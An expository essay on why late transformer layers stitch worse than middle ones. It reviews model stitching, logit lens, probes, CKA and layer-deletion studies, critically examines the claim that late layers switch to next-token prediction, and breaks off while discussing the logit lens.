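# Why late transformer layers stitch worse than middle layers, and whether next-token prediction explains it

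## Background: transformer layers and model stitching

Model stitching compares two neural networks by joining them. The first layers of one network process an input, a small trained map converts the result for a second network, and the later layers of the second network finish the computation. If the combined network still performs well, a simple conversion was enough to make the first network's internal state usable in the second. Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, applied the method to large language models and found that middle layers stitch reasonably well, while results worsen towards the later layers. To explain the drop, they inferred that late layers turn from forming high-level concepts to predicting the next token. Judging this explanation requires knowing what a transformer layer does and what a stitch tests.

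### From token to prediction

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers. They take a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. "Decoder-only" means that the computation at a position can use only that position and earlier ones. This section uses the last token, "is", in the text "The capital of France is" as its example.

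The model first looks up "is" in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. Each vector has *d* numbers, where *d* is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones. Each layer then adds its output at this position to the vector for "is". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream.

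Each layer makes two additions. The attention part moves information between positions, so at "is" it can fetch something from the vector at "France" and add it to the stream. The MLP part (multilayer perceptron, a small network with a nonlinear function in the middle) then works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the step from one layer to the next in one line:

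$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual-stream vector after layer $\ell$, and each $\Delta$ is what one part of the layer adds. Almost all recent transformers rescale the vector to a standard size before each part takes it as input, according to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). The stream keeps the unscaled sum. Because each part adds to the stream, information that one layer puts there stays unless a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

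After the last layer, *L*, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token. That yields one score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

where LN is the final normalisation. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If " Paris" got a probability of 0.5, the loss at this position is 0.69; if it got 0.05, the loss is 3.0. Training adjusts all the weights in all the layers to lower the average of this number over a very large amount of text.

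### Joining two models

Let model A have *n* layers and model B have *m*. To stitch them, one runs the first *k* layers of A on a text and takes the residual-stream vector *h* at each token position. The stitch replaces *h* with $Wh + b$, where *W* is a matrix and *b* a vector of B's width, and it uses the same *W* and *b* at every position. B's layers from number *t* onwards then run on the result, followed by B's own final normalisation and unembedding:

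$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U^B\,\text{LN}^B(B_m \circ \cdots \circ B_t\,(W h_k^A + b))\big)$$

Both models stay frozen, and training changes only *W* and *b*. Layer *k* of A is the source layer, the last one to run before the stitch. Layer *t* of B is the target layer, the first one to run after it. The stitching loss is the stitched model's next-token cross-entropy on text not used to train the stitch. Baek and colleagues train the stitch to lower next-token cross-entropy directly (task-loss training), while other researchers train it to reproduce B's internal vectors (direct matching).

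In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used direct matching to join GPT-2 small to the larger GPT-2 medium near the middle of both. On their test text, GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.07, GPT-2 medium 2.77, and the stitched model 3.08, so the stitched model performs about as well as GPT-2 small. Its loss is 0.31 higher than GPT-2 medium's, which means it assigns the right token a probability about 27% lower on a geometric average.

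Stitching requires a map even when A and B have the same width, because their coordinates are unrelated. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. Two models could therefore hold the same information along different directions, and feeding one model's activations directly into the other would produce meaningless output.

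The map has to stay simple, though. If the stitch were a deep network, it could take a crude early vector from A and compute whatever B needs, so a low stitching loss would mostly be evidence about the stitch rather than A. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) can rotate, stretch, shift and discard directions, but it cannot apply a nonlinear function. It also acts on one position at a time, so it cannot bring in information from other tokens. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) describes affine maps as the general consensus for this reason.

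Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested whether a linear stitch is too weak to make up for missing features. They put an untrained, randomly initialised network below the later layers of a trained one. The combination did badly, especially when the random network replaced many layers, so the stitch could not make up for the missing features. When they also retrained the upper layers, the results could be similar for trained and random lower layers. An affine stitch between models of width 2,048 and 4,096 still has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers in *W* alone.

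### Late source, late target, or both

The phrase "late layers stitch worse" is ambiguous because every stitch involves two layers. The grid below shows nine possible stitches between two 24-layer models, A and B, and the number of layers that run in each model.

| | Target layer 7 (early) | Target layer 13 (middle) | Target layer 21 (late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source layer 6 (early)** | 6 of A, 18 of B | 6 of A, 12 of B | 6 of A, 4 of B |
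| **Source layer 12 (middle)** | 12 of A, 18 of B | 12 of A, 12 of B | 12 of A, 4 of B |
| **Source layer 20 (late)** | 20 of A, 18 of B | 20 of A, 12 of B | 20 of A, 4 of B |

On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, B starts at the depth where A stopped. If the models have different numbers of layers, depth is measured as relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers in its model. Layer 12 of 24 and layer 16 of 32 are both at 0.5.

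Going down the middle column makes the source later. B's second half receives vectors from later and later layers of A, and a rising loss would mean that A's late vectors lack something B's middle layers use, or encode it in a form from which no affine map can recover it. Going right along the middle row makes the target later. Vectors from the middle of A enter B with fewer and fewer layers left to run, and a rising loss would mean that they do not yet contain what B's last layers work on. Going down the diagonal makes both later at once, and a rising loss there would suggest that the two models become less alike in later layers.

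Suppose that late layers in both models switch to next-token prediction, and that they do so in much the same way. The bottom right corner could then stitch very well while the rest of the bottom row and the right column stitch badly. So a change of function with depth most directly predicts losses away from the diagonal. To explain a loss that rises along the diagonal, we must also assume that A and B differ in how they carry out the late stage. The cells away from the diagonal are also harder to interpret because the total number of layers that run there varies from 10 to 38.

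A self-stitch, in which both halves come from the same model, provides a baseline. If the target layer directly follows the source layer, the perfect stitch leaves the vector unchanged, so any loss above that of the intact model comes from imperfect training of the stitch. Balogh and Jelasity point out that for other pairs of layers, a self-stitch cuts layers out of the model or runs some of them twice.

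### From vision networks to language models

Model stitching comes from computer vision. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) wanted to know whether different image classifiers capture the same visual information. They replaced the first layers of AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories, with the first layers of other networks. They then trained a bank of linear filters to connect the two parts of each hybrid, which they called a "Franken-CNN". Without a trained connection, the hybrids misclassified more than 99% of images.

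With a stitching layer, the hybrids' error depended on where the networks were joined and what the donor network was trained to do. AlexNet alone misclassifies 43% of test images. Hybrids joined after the first convolutional layer also misclassified 43% with every donor. When the networks were joined after the fifth, the error was 50% with a donor trained on the same ImageNet data and 65% with a donor trained to recognise places. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the early layers are generic and the fifth is more task-specific. All of these stitches joined the same layer in both networks, so they lie on the diagonal of the grid.

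Bansal and colleagues revisited model stitching and measured the stitching penalty, which is the error of the combined network minus that of the intact network supplying the upper layers. When two networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same kind of images from different random starting points, they could be stitched together at any layer with a penalty near zero. Bansal and colleagues also trained networks on degraded labels, such as ones that only distinguished animals from objects, and stitched them into a network trained on all ten labels. The first half of the layers worked as well as the original ones unless the labels were completely random, and the differences appeared in later layers.

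In vision, the late drop at matched depth was small or absent when both networks had trained on the same task, and larger when the tasks differed. Language models share the task of predicting the next token, so by analogy one would expect only a modest drop, at least between models with the same vocabulary. The analogy is loose because an image classifier chooses among ten or a thousand labels, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

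Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, applied model stitching to small language models. The models had three and four layers, with 9.4 and 13 million parameters, and came in two versions. One used the common GeLU nonlinearity inside the MLP, and the other used SoLU, which other researchers had designed to make neurons easier to interpret. They placed a linear stitch between the residual streams after the same layer in both models. At every layer they tried, feeding a SoLU model's vectors into a GeLU model hurt performance more than the reverse. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much information a layer can hold, so the GeLU vectors contain more of what the task needs.

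Brown and colleagues also stitched models to themselves as a control. A self-stitch could in principle reach a penalty of zero, but SoLU models did better on this test than GeLU models. Part of a stitching penalty can therefore reflect how hard the stitch is to train. That difficulty did not explain all of the penalty for stitching SoLU and GeLU models together, because both mixed combinations did worse than GeLU models stitched to themselves.

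Their other experiment bears more directly on late layers. It used BERT, an older language model that reads a whole text at once, in copies that an earlier team had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, but on a harder one some relied on grammar while others checked whether the two sentences shared words. Because all the copies descended from one model, Brown and colleagues could join them without a map. Joining copies at an early layer barely lowered accuracy. Once the lower model supplied more than three quarters of the layers, joining a grammar-using copy to a word-matching copy lowered accuracy considerably, while joining two copies of the same sort still barely lowered it. The loss therefore appeared only when the join was late and the two models solved the task differently. It is unclear whether this carries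 over to large models that predict the next token, and Brown and colleagues caution that their language models are small.

### Other ways of examining a layer

Stitching is one of several tools for finding out what a layer holds. Another is the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate vector $h_l$. In the notation of *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), the provisional prediction at layer *l* is $\text{softmax}(W_{\text{head}} \cdot \text{Norm}(h_l))$, where $W_{\text{head}}$ is the unembedding. Comparing these predictions across layers shows how the next-token prediction develops.

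A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a layer's vectors to test whether they can recover a particular piece of information, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's sentiment. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. Bansal and colleagues add that linear probes suit early layers poorly, because the information there may need further nonlinear processing before a linear classifier can separate the cases. In a stitched model, B's remaining layers can do that processing.

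Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, involves no training and no task. One runs the same inputs through two layers, records which inputs each layer places close together or far apart, and scores how well the two patterns agree, from 0 to 1. If *X* and *Y* hold the two layers' vectors, one row per input and with the column averages subtracted, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

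where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA and stitching can disagree. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding a thousand random coordinates to a layer's vectors: the CKA score falls, but a stitch can simply discard the extra coordinates and lose nothing. CKA is also symmetric, while a stitch from A into B may work where the stitch from B into A fails.

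## The experiment that found the drop

In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek and colleagues investigated whether different networks that learn the same facts encode them in equivalent ways, which they call universality. Much of the paper is about how small networks and language models represent family trees. The title refers to the hypothesis that encodings converge because many tasks compete for a network's limited capacity, which favours compact encodings that generalise. The researchers also stitched whole language models together as a further test of universality. They had not set out to study late layers, and their observation about them, with its explanation in terms of next-token prediction, takes up a few sentences in that part of the paper.

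Baek, Li and Tegmark revised the paper for NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, and retitled it *Investigating Representation Universality*. The revision keeps the stitching experiments on the same model families, but its abstract no longer mentions starvation. The abstract concludes more cautiously that it is hard to study how language models represent a graph because nobody has a known correct representation to compare against. It does not mention late layers, and neither does a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics. That summary describes the stitching results as mixed, with related architectures fitting together better than unrelated ones. It is unconfirmed whether the body of the revision keeps the sentence about late layers, so the claim rests on the 2024 text.

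### Joining the language models

In the 2024 text, Baek and colleagues count two encodings as equivalent if some invertible mapping turns one into the other without changing any of the decoder's answers. Their example is the relation "greater than", for which one network might place three numbers at 1, 2 and 3 on a line and another might place them at −3.14, 1.41 and 3.14. The order is the same, so a decoder that only checks which point lies further right gives the same answers for both. The linear CKA between the two placements is 0.94, not 1, because the spacing differs. Baek and colleagues therefore prefer stitching, which tests whether the second network can use the encoding.

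Their general form for the map between two networks is an "almost affine" transformation:

$$f(E) = b + \sum_k c_k E_k + \epsilon \sum_{k,l} d_{kl}\, E_k E_l$$

Here $E_k$ is the *k*-th number in the first network's vector, while *b*, $c_k$ and $d_{kl}$ are vectors of the second network's width. The last term is quadratic and makes the map slightly nonlinear, with ε keeping the term small. For pairs of language models they set ε to zero to keep the computation manageable, which leaves an ordinary affine stitch. The matrix of an affine stitch between Pythia-410M, which has vectors of 1,024 numbers, and Pythia-1.4B, which has vectors of 2,048, has 2.1 million entries. The quadratic term would have added more than a billion.

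They used eight models:

- OPT with 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, from Meta
- Pythia with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, from the research group EleutherAI
- Mistral-7B-Instruct, from Mistral AI
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also from Meta

Some stitches joined two sizes of model from one family, and others joined models from different families. Baek and colleagues trained and tested the stitches on text from the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English documents. They cut each document off at 2,048 tokens and measured the stitching loss on 2,000 randomly chosen test documents. We can learn little about stitching by comparing losses between families, because EleutherAI had also trained the Pythia models on the Pile, and the two "Instruct" models had extra training to follow instructions. Comparing stitching positions within one pair is safer, because the models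 and the test text stay the same.

The stitch's weights, written Λ, are trained to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\Lambda) = -\sum_i \log P(v_i \mid v_{i-1}, \ldots, v_0;\, \Lambda)$$

where $v_i$ is the token that really came next. The formula as printed in the paper lacks the minus sign. Minimising that version would make the right token as improbable as possible, so the omission is almost certainly a slip.

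Models from different families usually split text into different tokens, so the correct next token for a stitched model is not obvious. Model A receives the text in its own tokens, but the stitched model outputs a probability for each token in B's vocabulary. At each position, Baek and colleagues split the remaining text with B's tokenizer and use the first token as the right answer. Suppose A splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while B splits it into "unhapp" and "iness". After "un", the remaining text is "happiness", which B's tokenizer might split into "happi" and "ness". The right answer is then "happi", even though that token does not occur when B's tokenizer splits the whole word. The rule gives every position a target, but some of those targets would rarely occur when B's tokenizer splits ordinary text.

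### Where they placed the stitch

Baek and colleagues varied the position of the stitch in three ways. In the simplest, they cut both models at the same relative depth and moved the cut from early to late layers, following the diagonal of the grid in the background section. They report that stitching works across a range of positions, with slightly higher test loss than the original models.

The paper also includes sample text from three of these stitched models, none of which was joined at a late layer. Pythia-410M joined to Pythia-1.4B at 20% depth described functional magnetic resonance imaging as a way to "generate images of the heart". The sentence is grammatical, but the technique normally measures brain activity. OPT-2.7B joined to OPT-6.7B at 50%, and Mistral joined to Llama at 60%, also produced fluent sentences.

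Whether a stitched model is "slightly worse than the original" depends on which original it is compared with. Baek and colleagues use the average loss of the two intact models. The GPT-2 stitch by Chen and colleagues, for example, has a loss 0.16 above that average but almost equal to the smaller model's. When the two models differ a lot in size, a stitched model's loss could be above the average but no higher than the smaller model's.

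In another design, they kept the source layer fixed and moved only the target. They made one set of stitches with the source at one sixth of the first model's depth and another with it at half depth, which would be layers 4 and 12 in a 24-layer model. With the half-depth source, moving the target later means going right along the middle row of the grid.

Finally, they varied both layers and plotted the loss on a grid, with the source layer on the vertical axis and the target layer on the horizontal. A red line marks the stitches between layers at equal relative depth.

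The text describes the patterns in these plots but gives no loss values. The table below groups the findings by where the stitch starts and ends.

| Source | Target | Finding stated by Baek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | Anywhere | Extremely hard to stitch |
| Middle | Early | Can work, for example from layers 0–15 of Pythia-410M into layers 2–23 of Pythia-1.4B |
| Middle | Other parts of the model in general | Works reasonably well |
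| Middle | Late | Worse as the target gets later |
| Late | Early or middle | None |
| Same relative depth in both models | Same relative depth in both models | Works over a range of positions, slightly worse than the originals |

Baek and colleagues take the failure of the embedding layer to mean that the first few layers change the vectors drastically, turning tokens into useful concepts. Part of that is easy to accept, because the embedding of "is" is the same vector in every text, and a stitch that handles one position at a time cannot supply the context that B's skipped attention layers would have added.

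But the embedding would be hard to stitch even into B's first layer, before any such change has happened. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, each with its own embedding. For each coordinate of the larger model's vector, a stitch from Pythia-410M has to fit about 50,000 values with 1,025 parameters. It can fit them well only if the two embedding matrices already resemble each other. So we can't tell how much the early layers change just from a high loss at this end of the model.

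The Pythia example in the table goes the other way, from a fairly deep layer to a very early one. Baek and colleagues number layers from 0, so the output of the first 16 of Pythia-410M's 24 layers goes into the third layer of Pythia-1.4B. They infer that middle-layer vectors still contain some information about the individual token, and that a stitch can "reset" them to token-only vectors. The first inference is plausible, because whatever enters the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

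The reset is more doubtful, because task-loss training rewards the stitch only for a good final prediction. The stitch could just as well pass along most of what A has already computed, and B's 22 remaining layers could carry it to the output. *Model Stitching* reports a similar tolerance in small image classifiers, where accuracy is high when the source layer is later than the target layer, even if the two are far apart.

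### Family trees and the two blocks of layers

Baek and colleagues also compared layers with CKA. They prompted language models to recall the Kennedy family tree and then asked whether one person was related to another in a particular way. For each person named first in a question, they recorded the residual-stream vector at the last token of the name. The CKA score measures how similarly two layers arrange the family members' vectors.

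The arrangements tended to be most alike across models in the early-to-middle layers, where Baek and colleagues say models develop semantic concepts, and models of similar size tended to be more alike. Baek and colleagues also compared the models at one third of their depth, and included several family trees. The models had to learn one of these, an invented tree with the same shape as the Kennedys', from the prompt. Some groups of models stood out in this comparison, and most of the Llama models resembled one another.

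*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations* (2025) lists a 2024 paper by Baek and colleagues, apparently the one discussed here, among studies whose similarity measure did not reveal a diagonal structure, meaning that layers at equal relative depth did not stand out as the most similar.

The comparison within a single model is more relevant to late layers. In most models, the layers fell into roughly two blocks, and layers in the same block arranged the family more similarly than layers in different blocks. Baek and colleagues associate the earlier block with forming semantic concepts and the later one with predicting the next token, and they take the pattern as support for a two-stage account of how language models process knowledge.

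The blocks are useful evidence because they do not depend on how well a stitch was trained or how many layers run after it. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers will nearly always be similar. If the vectors changed at a steady rate, similarity would fade gradually with distance. Two distinct blocks suggest that much of the change happens around one depth.

It is less clear that the later block is about the next token. CKA compares arrangements of vectors and does not measure the model's predictions, so the two labels are Baek and colleagues' interpretation. The choice of token makes that interpretation harder to check. At the end of the first person's name, a decoder-only model has not yet processed the relation or the second person, and the rest of the question will usually be much the same whoever the first person is.

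If late layers mostly encoded the next token at that position, the vectors for different people should become fairly similar. CKA ignores the overall size of the differences, so it would compare the small differences that remained, which could reflect the next token or leftover facts about the person. Baek and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that the people's vectors often vary most by gender, with some information about generation in the directions after it. Linear CKA gives the most weight to the directions of greatest variation, so a change in the score might come from a change in how strongly the model encodes gender.

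### From the drop to next-token prediction

Having observed the drop, Baek and colleagues write that it "implies" a shift in late layers from forming high-level concepts to predicting the next token, which makes these layers quite different from middle ones. They compress several steps into that sentence. Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

1. When a middle-layer vector from A enters B, the stitching loss is higher the later the target layer is.
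2. The loss is higher because no affine map can turn A's middle-layer vector into what B's late layers need.
3. Vectors in late layers therefore differ from those in middle layers by more than a change of coordinates.
4. They differ because late layers do a different kind of work, rather than more of the same work.
5. This different work is predicting the next token.
6. Late layers no longer form high-level concepts, or do so much less.

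The experiment measured only the rising loss. Attributing that rise to a limit on what affine maps can do requires two assumptions. The first is that training found a nearly optimal stitch. Baek and colleagues do not give the learning rate, the number of training steps or the amount of text for their language-model stitches, and they do not describe a self-stitch that would show how much loss comes from training alone. The second is that the loss does not rise because a later target leaves fewer layers of B to run.

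If the stitches were nearly optimal, we could fairly conclude that late-layer vectors differ from middle-layer vectors by more than a change of coordinates, but we should expect that of any network whose layers do useful work. If an affine map could take a vector from layer 12 to layer 20 without loss, a single matrix could replace the layers in between, and those layers would be adding no useful information from other tokens, which is unlikely in a trained model.

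The step to a different kind of work is where I think the argument is weakest.

If all 24 layers of a model formed concepts, each building on the one before, sending a vector from layer 12 straight to layer 21 would still do more damage than sending it to layer 14, because it would skip more layers. A loss that rises as the target moves away from the source therefore fits this model as well as it fits one whose late layers switch to another task. Telling the two apart would require showing that the loss rises faster towards the end than the skipped layers alone can explain, and Baek and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

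The stitching loss also doesn't identify what different work the late layers do. They might settle the grammatical form of a word or adjust how confident the model is, and a middle-layer vector would lack the results of that work too. Support for the idea that they predict the next token comes from elsewhere. The unembedding comes directly after the last layer, so by then the vector has to contain a prediction. Baek and colleagues also point out that their account agrees with earlier proposals, including a four-stage description of the layers that Tegmark co-wrote. That agreement makes the explanation more credible, but the stitching experiment adds little support because several other accounts would also fit the drop.

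The claim that late layers stop forming concepts goes even further beyond the evidence. A layer can add evidence for the next token and refine a concept in the same step, and a layer that does both could still have a high stitching loss. Baek and colleagues summarize the stitching results more cautiously, writing that models of different sizes and architectures "may follow similar stages of knowledge processing".

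### Two readings of the claim

Baek and colleagues report that middle-layer representations stitch reasonably well to other parts of a model, but that "the stitching performance becomes worse as it's stitched to later layers". "It" most naturally refers to the middle-layer representation, so the sentence describes stitching from a middle layer to a late one. This is narrower than the claim that vectors from late layers stitch badly to any target.

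On their grid, the narrow claim covers the right-hand end of the middle row. The broad claim would also cover the whole bottom row, where the source is late, including the corner where both layers are late. Baek and colleagues include these late-source stitches in their plot of the full grid, but they do not discuss them separately in the text, which gives the broad claim little support. They report that stitches at equal relative depth work over a range of positions, and they do not single out late cuts as an exception. In their Pythia example, a source at two thirds of the model's depth successfully feeds an early layer. They call that source a middle layer, though, so the example does not show what happens at 80% or 90%.

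A shift to next-token prediction is enough to explain the narrow claim, but it explains the broad claim only if we also assume that A and B carry out the late stage differently (see the background section).

The narrow claim is also not direct evidence about what late-layer vectors contain. In a stitch from the middle of A to the end of B, A's late layers never run, and B's late layers receive a vector from the middle of A. The experiment includes no vector from an intact model's late layers, so a high loss can't show whether those layers have discarded any concepts.

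## How late layers turn features into a prediction

A high stitching loss doesn't show what the late layers do in an intact model. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) examined models one at a time and proposed that they all work through four stages. Early layers combine word pieces into words (detokenization). The next layers build up features of the text (feature engineering), later ones convert those features into candidate next tokens (prediction ensembling), and the last few narrow down the candidates (residual sharpening). Baek and colleagues cite this four-stage description to support their own explanation.

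A 2025 revision, with Lee as a fourth author, covers 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. The models range from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and include Pythia at the three sizes that Baek and colleagues stitched.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues first deleted one layer at a time, so that the residual stream ran straight from the layer before it to the layer after it. In a separate test, they swapped two neighbouring layers. The main results cover every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. On a million tokens from the Pile, they counted how often the altered and intact models ranked the same token first. They also measured the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, which is zero when these are identical and grows as they differ, and the entropy of the predictions, which is low when probability is concentrated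 on a few tokens and high when it is spread over many.

The damaged models kept 72–95% of their top predictions. That range presumably leaves out the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic and made the models spread their probability very widely. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, where attention and MLP run side by side, the first MLP depends only on the current token, and no later layer has learned to work with a vector that lacks that MLP's output. This may partly explain why Baek and colleagues found the embedding so hard to stitch.

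Middle layers tolerated both deletion and swapping. Swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that neighbouring layers can perform some of their computations in either order.

Swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions, while GPT-2's mostly stayed the same. Pythia's sensitivity to the swap does not show that its last layer has a special task, because there is no later layer to make up for the damage. The case for distinct late stages therefore depends on other measurements.

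### From word pieces to features

Detokenization starts from the embeddings of separate tokens, many of which are only fragments of words. Attention has to fetch the earlier fragments before the model can represent the whole word, so we would expect early attention to focus on nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each layer pays to the five preceding tokens and found that early layers concentrate on them more than later layers do. In the first few layers, attention also adds more to the residual stream, relative to the MLP, than it does later.

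*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) provides stronger evidence by intervening in the process. Busigin and Pinter took words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token and split them in two, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". A split succeeded if the vector at the second piece ended up close to the vector for the whole word. They then copied the output of a single component from a successful run into a failed one. Copying one early attention output closed 53% of the gap when the two words differed only in their first piece, and copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53% when they differed only in their second. So attention brings in the earlier fragment and the MLP combines it with the current one. Across twelve models, this process took up the first 6–30% of the layers.

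The feature engineering layers add information to these word-level vectors about what the words mean in context and about facts associated with them. Much of this information may help with predictions later in the text. To measure this, Lad and colleagues trained probes on the Word-in-Context task, which involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (for example, "bank" in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans). In every model, the probe's accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle and then declined. In the same layers, the logit lens showed little progress towards the final prediction.

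In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in how often the current word could be identified from its vector. They split single-token words into pieces, as Busigin and Pinter later did, and checked which input embedding was nearest to the vector at the last piece. In Llama-2-7B, the nearest embedding was the original word's more than 80% of the time at layer 15 of 32, and less often after that. They suggest that the vector may be turning into a prediction of the next token. But the test compares late vectors with *input* embeddings, so accuracy would also fall if the late layers kept the word's identity but encoded it along other directions.

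### From features to candidates

Prediction ensembling begins about halfway through the model. By then, in the text "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" should hold something like "capital city" and "France". The remaining layers have to raise the logit of " Paris". Lad and colleagues looked for the neurons that do this.

Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector, $w_{\text{out}}$, to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Applying the unembedding to that vector gives one score per vocabulary token:

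$$s = W_U\, w_{\text{out}}$$

The score $s_v$ is the amount by which the neuron pushes token *v*'s logit up or down per unit of activity, leaving aside the final normalisation and anything later layers do. A typical neuron nudges thousands of tokens slightly in both directions. The interesting ones push a small group of tokens hard, and two statistics pick them out:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v \left(\frac{s_v-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v \left(\frac{s_v-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

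Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all |*V*| tokens. Kurtosis is high when a few scores lie far from the rest, and the skew is positive if those scores are above the rest and negative if they are below. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. A neuron that raises the scores of 100 out of 50,000 tokens by one unit and leaves the others unchanged has a skew of about 22 and a kurtosis of about 498. Lowering those 100 scores instead would give the same kurtosis and a skew of about −22.

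Neurons with high kurtosis are prediction neurons if their skew is positive and suppression neurons if it is negative. Lad and colleagues found, for example, some neurons that promote words ending in "-ing" as a group and others that suppress them. Prediction neurons become common in the second half of the model and peak at about 85% of its depth, around layer 20 in a 24-layer model.

The word "ensembling" also implies that many neurons promote the same token, so losing a few of them changes little. The models' tolerance for missing layers fits that, but they tolerate missing layers just as well where features are still forming. The layer swaps in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL provide a more specific test. In the region of feature engineering, an MLP that ran one place too early produced an output closer to that of the layer it displaced than to its own usual output, so neighbouring MLPs seem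 to do overlapping work. In the second half, MLPs kept close to their usual output wherever they ran, and it was nearly orthogonal to their neighbours' output. Two orthogonal vectors can both raise the logit of " Paris", so these MLPs may still promote the same token. But they have become more specialised, and that shift about halfway through is some of the better evidence that later layers do a different kind of work.

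The neuron counts are harder to interpret because they include only neurons that write directly in the directions the unembedding uses. A neuron at one third of the depth could contribute just as much to " Paris" by writing in a direction that a later layer converts into one of these, but its scores would look unremarkable. The peak at 85% therefore shows where MLPs write in the unembedding's directions, and the model may have had the relevant information much earlier.

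### Narrowing the candidates down

Suppression neurons increase sharply near the end of the model and outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers. MLP outputs are also largest there in all 16 models. Entropy, measured with the logit lens, falls from about the midpoint onwards. Lad and colleagues conclude that the last layers remove features that are no longer needed and suppress unlikely tokens, which raises the probability of the remaining candidates.

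They tested this by running each layer in a block of five twice, in the order 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on, before the model continued as normal. If late layers sharpen the prediction, running them again should sharpen it further. Repeating a block in the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the final prediction below that of the intact model, and lowered it more than repeating an earlier block did.

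Lower entropy means that the model is more confident, but not necessarily more accurate. Lad and colleagues also report better benchmark scores when the repeated layers lie at 80–90% of the depth. Their example is Qwen on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the last stage "residual calibration". This name is more careful because calibrating a prediction can also mean making it less confident. The abstract also presents the four stages as a hypothesis.

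### Concepts that are also predictions

An older study makes it harder to separate forming concepts from predicting tokens. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) projected the output vectors of individual MLP neurons onto the vocabulary, much as Lad and colleagues did later. They sampled ten vectors per layer from a 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in each vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens. The top-scoring tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

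The students could assign 37% of GPT-2's top tokens and 55% of the other model's to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% and 23% for random vectors. The concepts appeared in every layer. A vector that favours "coffee" and "tea" represents the concept of drinks, and it also raises the probability that the next word will be a drink. If middle layers write many such vectors, they are already predicting in some sense while they form concepts, and the difference Baek and colleagues draw between the two activities is a matter of degree.

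Geva and colleagues had also seen signs of the suppression neurons. In most layers, the strongest neurons on balance raised the leading candidate's score or left it unchanged. Some lowered it sharply, but only in the last two layers of a 24-layer GPT-2 and the last three of the Wikipedia model. The most extreme effects came from under 2% of the neurons, which acted mainly on texts of three tokens or fewer and on tokens that were easy to guess, so they may not be typical of late layers.

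The prediction was often settled before the last layer. In 1,579 of 2,000 test texts, an MLP in an earlier layer of GPT-2 moved the eventual prediction into first place, and it stayed there. The same happened in the Wikipedia model for 1,184 of 2,000 texts.

### How much the logit lens misses

The main evidence that little prediction happens before the midpoint comes from the logit lens, which has a serious weakness. Training fitted the unembedding only to vectors from the last layer, so if layer 8, for example, encodes a good prediction along other directions, the lens will miss it.

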